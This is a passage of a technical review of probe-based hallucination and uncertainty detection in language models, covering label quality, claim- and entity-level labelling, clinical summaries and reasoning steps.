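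With long references, ROUGE-L can instead favor longer answers, because they have more chances to match. The baseline results on PubmedQA in *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) show how much this matters. With ROUGE-L as the label, MSP has a PRR of −0.46, and perplexity, which removes the effect of length, has a PRR of 0.53. With AlignScore as the label, their PRRs are −0.15 and 0.16, so the gap shrinks from almost 1 to about 0.3.

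A trained probe can also learn answer length, which is easy in PubmedQA because some answers are bare and others include an explanation. ProbeDrift has no length-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the in-distribution PRR of 0.39 length alone would achieve. Such a baseline would be easy to add because it needs no training or access to the model.

Other features of the text can mislead in the same way. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached nearly perfect scores on widely used hallucination benchmarks with a baseline that measures only text similarity. Under controlled conditions, most of the 22 methods they tested performed near chance. Only SAPLMA and their own method, DRIFT, consistently did better. Both are supervised probes on hidden states from upper layers. This supports the view that hidden states contain real information about errors, but it doesn't support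 preferring middle layers to later ones.

Srey and colleagues compared labels for training probes on Qwen-3-8B, using short answers from TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA. Labels from an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, consistently gave a higher AUROC than labels from ROUGE or AlignScore, so they recommend using a judge. Part of the advantage may arise because the same judge also supplies the test labels in their main experiments. In ProbeDrift, too, training on GPT-5's grades helped most when GPT-5 also graded the test answers. On short answers, it raised the leave-one-out PRR from 0.61 to 0.72 when GPT-5 supplied the test labels, a much larger gain than when AlignScore did.

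### Reasoning before the answer

A model that explains its reasoning may write a hundred words but give only one answer to check, which is right or wrong. Labelling is then easy, so any drop in the probe's performance must come from the longer text or from how the probe reads it.

Srey and colleagues tested probes on two multiple-choice datasets, ARC and CommonsenseQA, with Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They asked the models for a direct answer, a one-sentence explanation before the answer, or longer reasoning. Asking for reasoning did not lower the models' accuracy, but it often made the probes worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probes generally did worst with the one-sentence explanation. With longer reasoning, they recovered part of the loss and occasionally did as well as or better than with direct answers.

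The probe's performance therefore does not simply decline with length. Srey and colleagues suggest that one-sentence explanations consist largely of stock phrases that reveal little about correctness, while longer reasoning contains more relevant content. Longer reasoning also changes the answer's position and may dilute the useful tokens when the probe averages over all tokens. This explanation would fit the results on exact answer tokens, and a probe applied only to the answer after the reasoning could test it.

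The researchers saw similar patterns on StrategyQA and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, except that for Gemma on MATH-500, reasoning improved both answer accuracy and probe performance. They recommend direct answers as the default because these are stable and take little compute, but that advice helps little with problems that a model can solve only by working through them. For such problems, the builder should train the probe on outputs with the same kind of reasoning as those it will score.

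### How an early error affects later tokens

Token probabilities have a further weakness in long answers. Each token's probability is conditional on the text before it, including any mistakes. Vazhentsev and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 7B is asked which language has the most speakers in the world without being an official language of the United States. The model gives a low probability to its first word, "Spanish", but a high probability to every token after that, because the rest follows easily from "Spanish". A score that averages over the tokens makes the wrong answer look reliable.

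In a longer text, later claims can build on an earlier false one. The model may show some uncertainty at the first mistake but almost none at the mistakes that follow from it.

Vazhentsev and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating the probability that a token is true without assuming that the text before it is true. They simplify the problem by letting each token depend only on the one before. If c_i is the probability that token i is true, then

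c_i = a_i · c_(i−1) + b_i · (1 − c_(i−1)),

where a_i is the probability that token i is true if the previous token is true, and b_i the probability that it is true if the previous token is false. The language model supplies a_i as its ordinary token probability, but it does not supply b_i.

Suppose the first token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.40 and the other four have 0.95 each. The plain average is 0.84. If b_i is 0.05 throughout, the corrected values are 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.43, which average 0.42. The corrected average is lower because the first token's low probability also lowers the values of the later tokens.

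The method trains a regression model to estimate b_i from the attention weights between the current token and the previous one, in all heads and layers, and the two tokens' confidence values. The training targets require a truth value for each token, which is hard to define for a word such as "the". One version gives a token 1 if it appears in the reference text and 0 if it doesn't. The other combines this with the AlignScore of the whole answer, so that a correct paraphrase does not count as entirely false. Both versions have the problems of automatic labels on long text.

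Vazhentsev and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods, particularly on tasks with long outputs. They justify the dependence on one previous token by showing that Gemma 7B attends most to the immediately preceding token in 76% of cases. But the truth of a claim can depend on a name several sentences earlier, so the token with the most attention isn't necessarily the one that matters most for truth.

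The formula also reduces the influence of early errors over a long answer. Each step multiplies the previous value's influence by a_i − b_i, which is 0.90 in the example. About 12% of the first token's influence remains after 20 steps, and about 2% after 36 steps, at the end of a 37-token answer. In practice, a_i and b_i change from token to token, and an early error would keep its influence for longer where their difference is close to 1.

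## Long texts labelled claim by claim

A paragraph about a film may contain a dozen true statements and one wrong release date. With a single label for the paragraph, a probe has to predict how much the wrong date matters. If every statement has its own label, the probe only has to predict whether the date is right, which is much closer to scoring a short answer. Researchers have labelled claims, names and dates, single tokens and steps of reasoning in this way. But finer labels take more work to produce, and they come mostly from other language models, which also make mistakes.

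### From a generated text to labelled claims

Srey and colleagues follow an established procedure in which one model splits a text into claims and another checks them. When they asked Qwen-3-8B about the invention of WiFi, for example, it wrote that the inventor most commonly associated with WiFi is Victor W. Grantham, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard. Such a text becomes probe data in five steps:

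1. **Generate.** The language model writes up to 512 tokens about a person, a city, an invention or the like.
2. **Split.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite breaks the text into claims that each contain one checkable piece of information. The WiFi sentence has at least two, that people most commonly credit Grantham and that he was a researcher at Hewlett-Packard.
3. **Verify.** GPT-5.4-Mini labels each claim 1 if every detail is right and 0 otherwise. Vague, unverifiable or partly supported claims also get 0.
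4. **Map.** For every claim, Gemini also copies the shortest passage of the original text that contains it and gives the passage's start and end positions. These positions identify the claim's tokens.
5. **Pool.** The probe's features come from those tokens only, for instance as an average over the span.

The mapping step is necessary because Gemini rewrites each claim to make sense alone, while the hidden states belong to the original wording. If the text reads "she was born in Kent", the rewritten claim contains the person's name, but the tokens it maps to do not. Two claims from one sentence can also have overlapping spans. If the spans are identical, the probe has to give both claims the same score, even if one is true and the other false.

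Pooling over a span largely avoids dilution by the rest of the text. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer with five suspicious tokens, the mean score was 0.12 for the whole answer but 0.90 for the claim containing those five tokens.

The labels depend heavily on the judge. Srey and colleagues had a person check about 100 claims in each of three domains. Gemini marked every claim in the books sample as true, so its agreement with the person there was no better than chance, and the researchers used GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge instead. That judge had reference evidence for only one of the nine domains, a set of biographies. It accepted 33% of Qwen-3-8B's claims in that set but 67% in a second set of biographies, where it had no evidence. The two sets cover different people, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. But a judge that relies on its own memory could easily miss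 errors about obscure people.

### Linear probes and uncertainty heads on claims

Han, Band and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to this problem in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. According to Srey and colleagues, these probes take final hidden states as input, detected factual errors effectively, and still worked on texts by other models and about other entities. The new data in both cases were also long texts split into claims, so the change was smaller than moving from trivia answers to biographies.

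Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained uncertainty heads to score the span of each claim. These heads are the Uhead probes in the ProbeDrift comparison. The paper's tests on other domains use synthetic data. Stacey and colleagues note in their survey of robustness tests that the paper's evaluation includes a baseline based on token probabilities but no simple probe on a middle layer. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether attention is a better input than a middle-layer hidden state for scoring claims.

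ProbeDrift can't answer this either, because it applies the heads only to whole answers, to avoid needing claim-level labels. In that setting, the two-layer head's PRR on Llama's short answers fell from 0.63 in-distribution to −0.36 when the head was trained on a single dataset from another task.

### Hallucinated names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) label entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, rather than whole claims. An entity has clear boundaries in the original text, so no rewriting is necessary, and a probe can flag it while the model is still writing. A system that splits text into claims has to wait at least until the sentence is complete. However, labelling entities can miss errors that don't involve a false entity, such as when a text names a real person and a real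 company but is wrong about the link between them.

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts on scientific and other topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They count entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

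Their linear probe gives every token i a probability p_i of belonging to a hallucinated entity. By default it reads the layer at 95% of the depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, and the training loss includes the same maximum:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ BCE(y_s, max p_i).

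BCE is the cross-entropy loss used for ordinary probes. The first sum runs over all tokens, and the second runs over the labelled spans s and takes the maximum within each span. The weight w_i is 10 inside a span and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are not part of an entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose the span "born in 2002" has four tokens and only the last digits are wrong. If the probe gives the tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average token loss is 1.75, because the token loss penalises the probe for not flagging "born". The span loss is only 0.11, since one high score is enough. Training starts with the token loss, which gives the probe many examples to learn from, and later shifts to the span loss so that the probe can focus on the informative token.

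On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The AUROC rose to 0.90 when Obeso and colleagues added LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that modify the language model's weights, to all the layers before the probe. These adapters change the model that the probe monitors, so the researchers also added a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to the original.

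Probes trained on long text also worked well on short questions, but probes trained only on short questions did not perform as well on long text. The entity probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, and probes trained on one model could find hallucinations in the output of other models.

The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If 20 of 100 entities in a text were false, these rates would give about 16 correct flags and 13 incorrect ones.

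If labels on the models' own text had the same error rates, and the errors were unrelated to the probe's scores, Santilli and colleagues' formula would limit even a perfect probe to a measured AUROC of about 0.82, whatever the share of false entities. The actual values of 0.87 and 0.90 are higher, so either the labels are more accurate on the models' own text or the probe and the labels share some errors. For example, both might mark obscure but real names as false, since an entity that Claude couldn't verify counts as hallucinated.

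### The same entity probes on whole answers

The LoRA version of this entity probe was the ready-made probe that scored near chance on ProbeDrift's long answers. Stacey and colleagues treated each answer as a single entity to get one score per answer. The table compares the LoRA probe's PRR with that of a middle-layer SAPLMA probe under leave-one-out training, both for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test dataset | Entity probe, whole answer | SAPLMA, middle layer |
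|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| CoQA | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Short answers, average | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| XSum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| PubmedQA | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| CNN/DailyMail | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Long answers, average | −0.02 | 0.03 |

The entity probe had far more training examples than SAPLMA, some of them from TriviaQA. Its low scores don't directly contradict the AUROC of 0.90, because the two studies test the probe on different tasks. Obeso and colleagues test whether it can identify false names and dates within a text, while Stacey and colleagues test whether it can identify which of many summaries or answers is worst overall.

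The mismatch is small on short answers, because a trivia answer is often a single entity. A 54-word summary contains many entities and a lot of text outside them. If the score is still the highest token probability in the span, a single false alarm anywhere in the summary determines it. The meaning of an error also changes, because the entity probe learned to find statements that conflict with facts about the world, while AlignScore measures whether a reference text supports a summary. A summary that leaves out the main point may contain no false entity.

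The retest therefore shows that an entity probe can't simply be reused to score whole answers, but not that it fails to find false entities in unfamiliar text. Testing for that failure would require labelling the entities in ProbeDrift's long answers and scoring each one separately.

### Probes trained on short answers and tested on claims

Labelling individual claims takes a lot of work, so it would help if a probe could learn from existing question-answering datasets instead. Srey and colleagues tested this on texts about 500 entities in nine domains. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 short, yes/no and multiple-choice answers from their seven datasets, then applied them to the claims in the longer texts. For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies.

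The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight domains that supplied no training claims. Each average has a standard error of about 0.01. Layer top-m stands for the top-m probabilities taken from every layer.

| Training data and score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, last token of final layer | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Short answers, lookback ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
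| Short answers, Internal Variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Short answers, layer top-m | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Biography claims, last token of final layer | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Biography claims, Internal Variance | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| No training, entropy of token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| No training, semantic entropy from five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The probes trained on short answers keep some signal on long texts, and the better ones roughly match semantic entropy, which needs five generated answers. Srey and colleagues therefore recommend them as a low-compute starting point when no labelled claims exist. But plain entropy also needs only one generated text, requires no training, and does about as well as the best probe on all three models, so I'd use it first.

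Entropy scored respectably here, although scores based on token probabilities were close to useless for ranking whole long answers in ProbeDrift. Splitting the text into claims may have made such scores usable, but the two studies also use different texts and labels, so comparing them can't establish the reason.

Performance also varies greatly between domains. With Qwen-3-8B, the layer top-m probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on films and 0.62 on events. On Gemma's texts about events, the lookback probe scores 0.44, worse than guessing. Some of these figures are imprecise because the models make few mistakes in certain domains. Only 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books are false, and the standard errors for that domain are around 0.05.

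A probe that reads raw hidden states works far better when trained on a few labels from the kind of text it is tested on than on many labels from another kind. The next table shows AUROC for the last token of the final layer, tested on the same set of biographies that supplied the 256 claims.

| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 short answers | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
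| 256 biography claims | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

This agrees with Obeso and colleagues' finding that training on short answers is a poor substitute for training on long text. But most of the gain disappears outside the training domain. When trained on 256 biography claims, the final-layer probe for Qwen scores 0.78 on biographies and 0.62 on other domains. A bigger probe doesn't transfer better. With 128 labelled claims, a small multi-layer network scored 0.74 on biographies and 0.57 on the other domains, compared with 0.72 and 0.61 for a linear probe.

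Srey and colleagues also had models score claims written by other models. With probes on Internal Variance trained on short answers, the smaller Qwen-3-4B scored Qwen-3-8B's claims slightly better than Qwen-3-8B itself did, at 0.69 against 0.68, while Gemma reached 0.64. On Gemma's claims, Qwen-3-4B reached 0.63 and Gemma 0.59. Part of the signal must therefore be available to any model that reads the claim, not only the one that wrote it, perhaps because the claim looks implausible.

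### Unsupported spans in clinical summaries

The models in *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) only read existing texts, in this case hospital discharge summaries. Each token's label shows whether the patient's hospital record supports it. Two trained medical experts marked the unsupported spans, so the labels don't depend on an LLM judge.

One of the two datasets contains 100 summaries written by doctors, and the other contains 100 written by a language model. Unsupported spans make up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the model's. An unsupported span can still be true. For example, a doctor may tell a patient to keep taking a drug that the record doesn't mention but that the doctor knows about from another source.

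The method runs each summary through a language model twice, once after the hospital record and once without it. At every token it compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. One of the resulting features is the pointwise mutual information:

PMI_i = log P(token i with the record) − log P(token i without it).

If the record raises a drug name's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the name's PMI is 1.79. If the probability is 0.3 with or without the record, the PMI is 0, which suggests that the name doesn't come from the record. Other features measure the attention from the token to the record, how that attention changes between layers, the size of the hidden states in a sample of layers, and whether nearby words are medical terms. The largest feature set for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models has 454 features per token, which go into a logistic regression or a set of decision trees.

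The table gives results for BioMistral-7B, a model trained on biomedical text. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones.

| Method | Doctors' summaries, AUROC | Doctors' summaries, AUPRC | Generated summaries, AUROC | Generated summaries, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
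| Semantic entropy probe | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Reverse Probing, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Reverse Probing, decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

Reverse Probing far outperforms the eight baselines, but the comparison favours it because only it was trained on the experts' labels. The semantic entropy probe, the only supervised baseline, was trained to predict semantic entropy. Comparing Reverse Probing with an ordinary hidden-state probe trained on the same labels would show how much of its lead comes from its features rather than the supervision.

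The test is also small and in-distribution. Xiao and colleagues train on 80% of the cases in a dataset and test on the rest, so a test set of 20 generated summaries contains only about 23 unsupported spans. It contains many more tokens, but tokens in the same span are usually right or wrong together.

Xiao and colleagues found that the most consistent predictors were the token's neighbourhood and the difference between the model's raw output scores with and without the record. Comparing the two runs therefore matters at least as much as the internal state in either one. The approach suits summaries and other texts with a source document, but not a biography written from memory, which has no record to remove.

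### Long answers with exact labels

All the labels so far involve judgement by a person or a language model. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this with a benchmark called SALT. A program generates problems for six tasks, and each problem has exactly one correct long answer. A simple comparison can then mark every part of an answer as right or wrong, so errors in the labels can't explain a poor result.

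In the study, which covers more than 50 language models, confidence scores largely fail to rank the smallest units, called atoms, by correctness. The scores separate right from wrong better for whole lines. A score may therefore show which of two lines is more likely to contain an error, but not which item in that line is wrong.

Averaging may explain part of this difference. Suppose uncertainty scores are 0.2 standard deviations higher for wrong atoms than for right ones. A wrong atom then scores higher than a right one 56% of the time. If each line has ten atoms with independent noise, the average score of an all-wrong line is higher than that of an all-right line 67% of the time. If the bad line has only one wrong atom, this falls to 52%, so averaging makes lines easier to rank than atoms only when errors are grouped in the same lines.

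SALT's interventions suggest that early errors often cause later ones. When the researchers corrupted atoms in the text a model had already written, later errors became more likely, and the effect depended mainly on how much of the preceding text was correct. A longer preceding answer also increased errors, but only up to a limit. Early errors can also make the token probabilities of later atoms misleading.

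These findings concern the models' confidence scores, and a supervised probe might do better on single atoms. Still, the findings make noisy labels a less convincing explanation for weak claim-level results. Testing probes on SALT's tasks would also show how much of a probe's error remains when every label is correct.

### Steps of reasoning

In a worked solution, the natural unit to label is a step, but labels are harder to define for steps than for separate facts. If a model miscalculates in step 3 and then reasons correctly from the wrong number, step 4 is a valid inference with a wrong result. A probe trained to detect bad inferences should accept step 4, while one trained to detect wrong results should reject it.

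Two studies have applied probes to reasoning of this kind. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probe hidden states so that a model can verify its own work. Their probe is a small multi-layer network similar to SAPLMA. Stacey and colleagues list the study as testing on other datasets, from both the same task and different tasks, but not as including an untrained baseline based on token probabilities or a probe limited to a middle layer. In *ReProbe* (2026), Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues use attention-based features to score multi-step reasoning. They aim to make test-time scaling (using more compute on each question to improve answers) more efficient. A reliable score for each step could let a system abandon a bad solution early.

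Srey and colleagues examined which tokens of a reasoning text a probe should use. They had Gemma-3-12B explain its answers to the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, then averaged the features over the final answer alone. This improved some hidden-state features but made several features based on token probabilities much worse. Averaging only over sentences that contributed to the reasoning had smaller and less consistent effects. Dilution by irrelevant tokens therefore only partly explains why probes often do worse after reasoning.

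The problem also affects methods other than probes. On SALT, reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This happened both when a prompt asked for reasoning and when the models had learned it in training.

### The layers these probes read

None of these results compares a middle layer with the final one on the same labelled claims. Obeso and colleagues' main results come from probes placed at a fixed depth, 95% of the way through the model's layers. That depth may suit their LoRA version, because adapters in the earlier layers can change the activations the probe reads. It isn't evidence that the same depth is best for a linear probe on an unmodified model.

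Srey and colleagues test only one raw hidden state on claims, that of the last token at the final layer. It transfers poorly to new domains, but Internal Variance and layer top-m differ from it in much more than layer depth, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Xiao and colleagues give their classifier features from many layers at once, and Shelmanov and colleagues use attention and token probabilities instead of hidden states.

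Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled texts, so a direct comparison needs no new labels. Someone could train a linear probe at every layer on the biographies and test it on the legal texts, once with the mean over each entity's tokens and once with the maximum. This would show whether the middle layer's advantage on texts unlike the training data also holds when each label covers a single name or date.
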